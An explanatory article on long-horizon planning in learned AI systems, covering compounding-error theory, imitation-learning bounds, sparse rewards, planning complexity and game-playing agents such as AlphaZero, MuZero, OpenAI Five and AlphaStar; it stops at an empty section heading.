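# Long-horizon planning in learned AI systems and how it is measured

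## What long-horizon planning is

Long-horizon planning is choosing a long series of steps towards a goal, where the early steps limit or enable the later ones. People do it when they build a house or run an election campaign. Computer programs have done a narrow form of it for decades, on problems that people first wrote out in full. More recently, researchers have asked whether systems that learn from data or experience can do it too, which is hard to test.

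A good example is a company moving its payment records from an old database to a new one without switching off its service. Willison (2023), summarising how engineers at the payments company Stripe handle such moves, gives four stages. The software first writes every change to both databases. Engineers then switch reading to the new database, then switch writing, and finally delete the old data. Deleting the old data first would break the service and may be impossible to undo.

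The field's basic terms apply to this case. The *state* is how things stand at a given moment, which here means which records are in which database and where each part of the software reads from. An *action* changes the state. The *goal* is the state somebody wants to reach, where every record is in the new database and the old one is gone. A *plan* is a series of actions that should lead from the present state to the goal. *Feedback* is what comes back after an action, such as an error message or a failed test, and *replanning* means changing the remaining steps in response.

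Feedback on a plan can come late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells tools for database migration, reports that the failures that need an engineer's attention rarely happen while the data is being copied. They happen in the hours after the switch, when a query that was fast on the old database becomes slow, or requests from a service nobody had mapped start to time out. The step that caused the failure may have come much earlier in the migration.

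### Planning and execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines *planning* as deciding what steps to take and in what order. *Execution* means carrying those steps out. Planning can happen before the first action or along the way.

When a finance team at Google prepared a move to Spanner, one of the company's own databases, people did most of the planning and an AI coding tool did much of the execution. *Spanner migrations* (Mathapati, 2026) reports that the engineers set the stages themselves: copy the historical records, make every component write to both databases, and compare the two copies. More than thirty components needed the same careful rewrite. A script gave the tool one component at a time, along with the existing code and the layout of the new tables. The tool wrote the new version and its tests, and the script ran the tests. If one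 failed, the script sent the error log back to the tool for another attempt.

Still, the boundary depends on what counts as a single step. "Rewrite this component" is one step in the engineers' plan, but a small planning problem for whoever does it.

Studies often use two measures of performance over many steps. *Step accuracy* is the share of single steps a system gets right. Sinha and colleagues score each step on its own, so a step counts as correct even if it starts from an earlier mistake. *Horizon length* is the number of steps a system completes without failure at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with high step accuracy may still have a short horizon length, because small errors compound.

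### Long tasks, long contexts and memory

A *long-horizon task* is one that needs many dependent steps between the starting state and the goal. A large job made up of independent steps does not qualify. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same standard, the rewrites at Google are closer to thirty short tasks than to one long one, and the engineers could queue ten of them overnight. A migration is a long task because it goes from copying to double writing to the final switch, and each stage depends on the one before.

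Long tasks also differ from long texts, though the two are easy to confuse. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can take in only so much text at once, a limit called the *context window*. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language models that carry out long tasks, treats context length as a property of the model, the horizon as a property of the task, and *long-term memory* as a property of the whole system. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one. A long context, a long horizon and long-term memory can each occur without the others.

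An AI system with a small context window could carry out the whole migration if it kept a checklist in a file and opened one component at a time. Conversely, a task can require a very large context window but only a single answer, as when someone pastes the project's million words of source code into a model and asks which component still writes to the old database. Memory without a long task is also common, and Chen and colleagues mention a system that stores a user's preferences between short, unrelated conversations.

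In practice the three are hard to tell apart. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that long tasks often outgrow the context window and that the standard remedies all involve irreversible choices about what to keep. The software around the model may, for instance, replace the early part of the record with a summary. If that summary drops a remark that the accounts department needs the old tables until the end of the month, a sound plan will fail at its last step. An observer who sees only the failed migration cannot tell whether the plan was bad, a step went wrong or a fact went missing. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes another approach, in which the model writes notes to files that persist between sessions and reads them when needed.

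### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for three different quantities.

A task's horizon can be counted in steps, but the count is meaningful only if we first define a step. Chen and colleagues define the horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the initial state and completion, and they treat that number as independent of the system attempting the task. This independence does not fully hold, because one system may edit a file line by line while another writes the whole file in one action. METR gives this as a reason why AI systems often take fewer actions than people on the same task.

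A system's *time horizon* measures its performance by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the system can work alone. A system with a two-hour time horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

The remaining sense comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Here the horizon is how far ahead a reward still counts. The program tries to maximise the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and R₂ the one after it. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a reward 1,000 steps away, which is multiplied by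 γ¹⁰⁰⁰. With γ at 0.99, that reward keeps about 0.004% of its value, while a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses the term "effective horizon" for a distance such that rewards far beyond it are ignored. If the slow queries in the new database show up a thousand actions after the mistake that caused them, the mistake barely lowers the sum that a program with a short horizon tries to maximise.

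The discount factor, γ, can change which action is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a program stands at a fork and the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. If the other branch gives an immediate reward of 10, the program should go right only at γ = 0.5, out of these three values. At γ = 0.1 the gain of 50 hardly counts, and at γ = 0.9 the later loss cancels most of it. A discount factor close to 1 makes distant rewards count for more, but it doesn't help the program find a way to reach them.

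The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Copying a thousand tables takes a thousand steps but hardly any thought, while ten design decisions with twenty options each allow 20¹⁰ sequences, roughly ten trillion. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, start from the worst case, where only one sequence earns a reward and a learner may have to try nearly all of them. They then propose to measure difficulty by how many steps ahead one must search exhaustively to identify the best next action. By this measure, a ten-step task can be harder than a thousand-step one. They call the measure the "effective horizon" too, although it is unrelated to discounting.

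### Two families of learned system, and how they might plan

Most of the evidence concerns two families of system, the first of which is reinforcement-learning agents. An *agent* is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and observes the results. At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Over many attempts it learns a *policy*, a rule for picking the next action from what it observes. Some of these agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts what their actions will lead to.

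The other family starts from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent inside a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a control loop. In the migration, the model might write a command, and the harness would run it and return the output. A long task can therefore fail or succeed because of the harness. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem in the field how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

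Either kind of system could plan by explicit *search*, comparing possible action sequences before choosing an action. A reinforcement-learning agent with a world model can try several sequences inside that model and take the first action of the best one. With a language model, a harness can generate several possible continuations, have them scored, and backtrack when one turns out badly. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to the Tree of Thoughts method.

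A language model can also leave the search to a *classical planner*, a hand-built search program that solves formally specified planning problems. These problems are usually written in *PDDL*, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies the starting state, the goal, and the possible actions with their conditions and effects. For example, the action "delete the old data" would require that no component still reads the old database, so the planner would never place the deletion before that condition is met.

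Language models can plan in a different way, by writing out their reasoning as text. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before it answers. It may write out all the stages of the migration and then follow them, or write one step, look at the result and think again. Chen and colleagues report that committing to a plan early keeps the actions consistent but makes surprises harder to handle, while committing later makes them easier to handle but requires more computation and sometimes makes the actions less consistent. Written plans are convenient for researchers because anyone can read them, but they may not match the computation that picks the action.

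Planning might also happen inside the network, without written steps or a separate search program. A neural network computes its output through a long series of numerical operations. Some of the intermediate numbers could represent a step well ahead and influence the next step accordingly. This could occur in a game-playing agent or a language model, and from the outside it would look like any other quick response.

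A system may also complete a long task without planning. A model trained on thousands of accounts of database migrations may give the four stages in the right order because people usually write them in that order. A game-playing agent may have learned a good response to every position it meets. Neither would be comparing possible futures, so success on a long task is weak evidence of planning unless the task is new enough to rule out these explanations.

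### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the question with several designs, and each controls one part of it by giving up another. Sinha and colleagues, for example, give the model the plan, so their test isolates execution but doesn't measure planning.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How the difficulty of learning grows with the number of steps and options | The worst case may be far from the tasks people care about |
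| Game-playing systems | Whether a trained agent wins where early moves have late consequences | Fixed rules and almost unlimited practice |
| Formal planning problems | Whether a proposed plan reaches the goal | The problem arrives complete and correctly described |
| Execution tests | How many steps of a known plan a system carries out correctly | Planning, which the test removes on purpose |
| Studies of network internals | Whether a network represents later steps before it reaches them | A representation may exist without affecting the action |
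| Simulated worlds | Whether an agent keeps working towards a goal through many rounds of feedback | Model, harness and simulator all affect the score |
| Human working time | The length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate | Mostly clean, well-specified software tasks |
| Records of AI systems at work | What systems get done in real jobs | People choose the tasks, step in to help and often report on their own products |

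## Why long sequences are hard to learn in theory

A long task offers more chances to fail than a short one. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability *p*, that *p* stays the same throughout and does not depend on what happened earlier, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the horizon length at a success rate s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms:

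t = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, a system with 99% step accuracy has a horizon length of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% step accuracy has a horizon length of about 693.

Sinha and colleagues, who derive this formula, find it encouraging because small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon when p is close to 1. In that range, the horizon length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. The much larger gain from 80% to 90% lengthens the horizon only from about three steps to between six and seven.

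The length of task a system can complete also depends on the success rate required. The 99% system has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row and a 90% chance of completing ten. The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the same constant-failure model to tasks measured by how long they take humans, which a later section covers.

A system can extend its horizon by checking its own work. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and the 99% system gets the 693-step horizon of a 99.9% system. But if it also spoils one correct step in a thousand by "repairing" it, the failure rate nearly doubles and the horizon drops to about 350 steps. The system also has to catch errors while it can still repair them. In the database migration described earlier, noticing a mistake after the old data is gone is little help.

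### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of the formula is an argument that language models cannot be trusted with long outputs. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before it. LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, called such models "doomed" in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

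LeCun's formula concerns imperfect next-token predictors and does not limit what an autoregressive model could express in principle. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that the chain rule of probability lets us break any distribution over texts into a series of next-token probabilities, so a perfect predictor could produce any text. For imperfect predictors, Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. With a rate of 0.1%, this would take about 700 tokens. Language models often write working programs much longer than that, so either their fatal errors are far rarer than one in a thousand tokens or most of their errors are not fatal.

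Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun had himself acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption" in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) from the same month as the Harvard lecture.

LeCun's argument does not require errors to be independent. Let q be the chance of an error at a given step if every earlier step was correct. The chance of a flawless sequence is the product of the (1 − q) terms for all the steps, and it falls exponentially with length as long as q stays above some fixed positive level. The argument does require two more doubtful assumptions, that q does not shrink towards zero as the text goes on and that errors cannot be corrected later.

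*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 such key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the other tokens are all correct, the whole answer is right about 60% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, the figure would be 0.004%. But accuracy avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If they stay at 5% of the total, accuracy still declines exponentially, though more slowly. The slower growth in key tokens is plausible but untested. The paper presents it as a hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in its model together.

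The stronger reply is that a system may be able to recover from its errors. Miranda suggests modelling the system as either on track or off track, with some chance of returning at each step. Suppose it goes off track with probability 1% per step and, once off, returns with probability 10%. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, and this is still true at step 10,000. Miranda's example of a system that might behave this way is a language model paired with a program that checks mathematical proofs. When the program rejects a step, the model tries another, so the error only causes a delay.

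Some theoretical work rules out recovery from errors by definition. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the distance between a model's output and a reference text so that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This measure suits a text in which every word counts, but not a task where only the final state counts, such as writing a program that must pass its tests.

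An error can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula, not fitted to data, in which the failure probability at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where c measures how much earlier errors in the text raise the risk of new ones. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the risk at step 200 is about 0.7%. This effect doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because such a run has no earlier errors to raise the risk. It does matter for the reply to LeCun, because a system that makes more mistakes after its first one will find it harder to recover. Sinha and colleagues did measure a fall in step accuracy over long tasks, as the section on execution tests describes.

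Error correction helps only if an error leaves a visible sign, the system looks for it, the repair succeeds more often than it does harm, and the damage is reversible. Code and formal proofs meet these conditions fairly well, but a business decision whose results arrive a year later mostly doesn't.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as an LLM. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, discusses systems in which a language model generates many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. LeCun calls these "no longer pure LLMs", so their success would not count against his position. In the 2024 interview, he objected to this approach mainly because he considered it wasteful, and he expected systems that plan their answers to look very different from autoregressive models. The reasoning models that followed still write one token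 at a time, but they use more tokens on harder problems and can correct themselves along the way, which is a smaller redesign than he expected.

### Copying an expert

The interviewer Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether the truth in the training data would pull a model back on course. LeCun said no, for a reason separate from the formula. He argued that developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the model may produce nonsense on the rest. Researchers have stated this worry more exactly in the theory of *imitation learning*, where a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions.

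The simplest way to train a system to imitate an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which treats every recorded moment as a separate training example, with the expert's observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. If a car is trained on recordings of a careful driver, nearly all of its examples show the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where it has few examples to go by, so it makes larger errors and drifts further. The car's own actions have caused a *distribution shift*, meaning that the states it encounters differ from those it was trained on.

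Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how many points a learner can lose through errors in imitating an expert. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and that each of T steps is worth up to one point. At each step there is a chance of about ε that the learner leaves the expert's path. In the worst case it never gets back and loses all the remaining points, which can be nearly T. Over T steps, the expected loss is therefore up to εT². If each error lost only one point, the expected loss would be εT. With ε at 0.1%, the bound for a 100-step task is 10 points out of 100. For a 1,000-step task it is 1,000 points out of 1,000, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, recall that Ross and Bagnell also constructed a three-state problem on which the loss does grow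 this way.

A year later, Ross and colleagues published DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with the problem. The learner drives, and the expert records the right action for every state the learner reaches. These examples join the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. Because the learner has driven to the edge of the road, the data now include examples of what to do there.

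How much DAgger helps depends on *recoverability*, Foster and colleagues' term for the largest loss, μ, that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's expected loss is at most about μεT, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. If a wrong action loses at most 5 points, the 1,000-step task with ε at 0.1% has an expected loss of at most about 5 points. If one wrong action can take the car over a cliff, μ can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

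For years researchers took this to mean that learning from recordings alone is inherently worse over long horizons. Foster and colleagues found that the problem lay partly in the old analysis. They studied behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, and which is also the standard way to train language models. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they showed that the expected shortfall is at most about

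8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and N is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the length of the task does not appear in it.

The proof uses the fact that the learner and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether one follows the learner or the expert, so the proof does not have to account for a shift between the two sets of states. If the learner copies the whole run correctly 99% of the time, it loses at most 1% of the total reward available.

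The length of the task can still come in through R or N. If every step brings a reward, R grows with the horizon H. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, then the logarithm of N grows with H as well. Foster and colleagues give four cases for a consistent expert:

| How the loss grows with the horizon H | Same learned rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | Not at all | In proportion to H |
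| Every step can bring a reward | In proportion to H | With the square of H |

Neural networks that use the same parameters at every step, such as language models, belong in the left-hand column. The result also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, which nobody can guarantee when the expert is a person. If the expert's choices vary and every step brings a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even in the left-hand column.

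Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy an expert in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, over runs of different lengths. With rewards scaled to the same total, performance did not get worse as runs got longer, and in BeamRider it improved slightly. Simplified experiments with text generation had largely the same results, with more exceptions.

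This result is compatible with the pᵗ formula because the formula treats step accuracy as fixed, while Foster and colleagues allow it to improve. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises. The guarantee requires demonstrations as long as the task, so it doesn't cover a system that learns from short runs and then has to complete long ones.

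### Rewards that come late

A reinforcement-learning agent has no expert to copy, so it must first find a successful sequence of actions by chance. This is hard when the reward is *sparse*, meaning that most actions bring none. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with four possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns a reward. There are 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, so an agent choosing actions at random and making a million attempts per second would take about 13 days on average to succeed. With ten more steps, it would take over 36,000 years.

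Intermediate rewards greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the same 20-step task has a rewarded checkpoint every five steps, and the agent can restart from the last one it reached, each five-step stretch has only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. The four stretches together take about 4,100 attempts.

Once a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions led to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. LeCun and Manyika give the example of chess and Go, where a player has to finish the game to find out whether a series of moves was any good. The usual remedy is a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given position. If a position looked good but the game ended in a loss, training lowers the estimate for that position and then, over many games, for the positions that led to it, all the way back to the opening.

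Language-model agents face the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues find across the research on long tasks that a single reward at the end provides less information as the horizon grows. Under the pᵗ formula, an agent with 99% step accuracy and no way to correct its errors would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Nearly every attempt would score zero, which gives no way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Developers respond by scoring individual steps, often with another trained model. Chen and colleagues warn that this may introduce bias, because the scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress.

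The discount factor γ also limits how far back credit can reach. The *effective horizon* is usually defined as the sum of the weights γ gives to successive rewards, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Discounting is linked to compounding error, because discounting by 0.99 is mathematically the same as assuming a 1% chance at every step that the task ends and no further reward arrives. Setting γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon but makes learning less stable. A constant error of one point in each step's predicted reward adds up to an error of 100 points in the value estimate at γ = 0.99, and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

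### Planning with an imperfect model, and with a perfect one

An agent could avoid much of this trial and error by trying out actions inside a world model, which is the redesign LeCun prefers. His Harvard lecture describes a system that applies its world model repeatedly to predict where a series of actions would lead, then searches for the series with the lowest predicted cost. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can compound in this design too.

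How fast the errors grow depends on the world being modelled, even when the model's accuracy at a single step is the same. Suppose a robot's model adds an error of up to 1 cm to its predicted position at each step, and any existing error is multiplied by L at the next step. After t steps the total error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹ centimetres. If L is 1, the errors add up to as much as 50 cm after 50 steps. If L is 1.1, as it might be for an unstable object like a tall stack of boxes, the total can exceed 11 metres after 50 steps. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a ball rolling in a bowl, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds 10 cm.

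Search can make prediction errors more harmful, because a planner that compares thousands of predicted futures picks the one that looks best, and a future may look best because the model is wrong about it. The standard defence is to carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*, and LeCun notes in the interview that they have planned rocket trajectories with related methods since the 1960s. Fresh observations remove the accumulated error. But the planner still uses the long forecast to choose the first action, so replanning helps less when an early step permanently rules out other options.

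Another defence is to forecast in less detail. A coarse model takes fewer and larger steps, so there are fewer places for errors to build up. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. A traveller plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, and works out how to find a taxi only once he is in the street. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, because too much is unknown in advance. In 2024 LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of detail, and in the 2026 conversation he still said that such layered models would be needed.

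Planning can be hard even with a perfect model. Bylander (1994) studied problems much like those written in PDDL, where a list of true-or-false facts describes the state, and proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that a fast general method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two conditions and two effects.

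Long sequences are hard to learn partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. A problem described by a hundred true-or-false facts can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 64 discs take about 18 quintillion, even though the rules are short and the method for choosing each move is simple.

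Bylander's theorem is about the hardest problems that can be written in this notation, and most problems people care about are not among them. For example, one can rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but few people need it. A computer can also quickly determine whether a plan exists if no action ever undoes a useful fact or requires a fact to be false. Worst-case results apply to human planners as much as to machines. They describe how difficulty grows with size, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular problem with thirty facts is out of reach.

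The same caution applies to Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem and to the 20-step task with a single correct sequence. Both are possible, but they don't show how often real tasks are like that. Real tasks often differ because people have arranged them so that mistakes can be corrected. In the database migration, the double-writing stage adds steps, but it also makes most mistakes easy to undo, because engineers can return to the old database.

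## Evidence from AI systems trained to play games

The first clear cases of learned systems handling long series of dependent decisions came from games. In Go, a stone can decide a fight a hundred moves after a player places it, and the rules clearly determine the winner. A program can also practise against copies of itself (*self-play*) for as long as its developers can pay for the computers.

AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It learned first from human games and then through self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calling the new system AlphaZero.

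### How AlphaZero chooses and learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, which estimates how promising the move is, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search improves on these estimates by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the search includes that value in the running average for every move that led to it.

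At each position along the way, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of earlier simulations through the move, N is the number of those simulations, P is the network's probability for the move, and T is the number of simulations through all moves from that position. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) kept AlphaZero's constants for board games and give c as about 1.25, rising very slowly as T grows. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has tried relatively few times.

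Suppose there are two moves, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Move A has an average value of 0.55 after 80 simulations, and the network gave it a probability of 70%. Move B has an average of 0.50 after 20 simulations and a probability of 30%. A scores 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66, while B scores 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, so the next simulation tries B even though A has the higher average. If that simulation ends in a position worth 0.10, B's average drops to 0.48 and its score to 0.65, and the search goes back to A.

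AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training and then favours the moves that most simulations went through. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first part compares the value v that the network predicted with the actual result z. The second part, summed over the legal moves, compares the network's probabilities p with π, the share of simulations each move received. If the search in the example stopped after 101 simulations, A would have 80 of them, or 79%, and training would push the network's 70% towards that figure. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better targets for the network.

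AlphaZero can play games much longer than its search because it explicitly compares possible continuations only some moves ahead and relies on a learned value estimate for the rest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical Go game at 150 moves with about 250 options each, so 800 simulations from an early position stop far short of the end of the game.

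AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but used its neural network to choose them far more selectively. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which is good evidence that search contributed to its play and that it had not simply memorised good moves.

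### Searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to determine what position follows each move. MuZero, developed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns a world model instead. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The last part outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search works as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next without using the game's rules.

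MuZero's hidden state is trained only to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, over five steps at a time. It doesn't have to represent the board, so the model can ignore details that don't affect the choice of action. This partly addresses the problem of compounding prediction errors.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. A more telling test gave both programs up to ten seconds per move at Go, about a hundred times longer than the searches MuZero had trained with. MuZero still played as well with its learned model of the game as AlphaZero did with a perfect one.

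Search mattered less in Atari video games. MuZero beat the best earlier system, which did not search, in 42 of 57 games, but its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per decision. It played well even with a single simulation, which means following the network's first guess. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari, and that the network had learned during training to choose the actions search would have found. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, but MuZero's discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of only about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of play.

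### Long games without search

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and a game takes about 45 minutes. When OpenAI announced its Dota project in 2018, it wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long horizons to need fundamentally new methods. It gave the example of *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where one part of a system sets subgoals and another pursues them. OpenAI Five, the system that Berner and colleagues describe, used no hierarchy of this kind and no tree search. A separate copy of one network with a memory controlled each of the five characters and picked an action about every eighth of a second.

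AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system, played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues chose a method without search partly because search would have had to rely on an imperfect model of the game (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

| System and game | Decisions per game | Discount factor | Training | Search during play |
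|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | About 80 | None | 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each | Yes |
| MuZero, Atari | Up to 27,000 | 0.997 | 20 billion frames in 12 hours | Yes |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | About 20,000 | 0.9993, raised in later tests | 180 days, with up to 1,536 GPUs for the learning step | No |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Thousands | None | 44 days for 12 agents with 32 processors each | No |

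OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That total includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, which were counted as wins. Without them, the win rate is 99.0%.

Berner and colleagues also continued training an agent with longer horizons than the roughly three minutes set by its original discount factor. Its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, six to twelve minutes, but the gains shrank. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, so the agent was learning from consequences thousands of steps away.

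OpenAI Five's developers made the game easier for it to learn. They rewarded it for intermediate results such as collecting resources, and found these extra rewards important for training. They also used hand-written scripts to set the order in which characters bought items, and limited the system to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

AlphaStar's main reward came only from winning or losing, without a discount, but its training relied more on human games. An agent that fights well with ground units plays worse when it first tries flying ones. Vinyals and colleagues thought trial and error was highly unlikely to produce the thousands of precise steps needed to build an air force and use it well. They therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning they penalised it for straying far from human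 play, and sometimes rewarded it for following a human *build order*, the sequence in which a player constructs the first 20 buildings and units. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

A build order is a high-level plan. The finished AlphaStar could play without one, but it had practised with thousands that people had worked out, so it is weaker evidence against the need for hierarchy than its architecture suggests. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that agents trained only on recorded games won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation-only version.

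In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, a simpler online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The network needed less help than earlier systems, learning through plain self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the game's public ladder.

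These results show that a system can play well over thousands of decisions without search or an explicit hierarchy. Such systems may still plan, because a network might compare possible futures internally. A later section examines this possibility in chess and Sokoban networks. The results also don't show whether a learner can find a long sequence of actions when nearly every attempt fails. In self-play between equals, one side wins almost every game, so even two beginners produce examples of both good and bad play. A beginner attempting a database migration has no such opponent and may fail every time.

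### When almost every attempt fails

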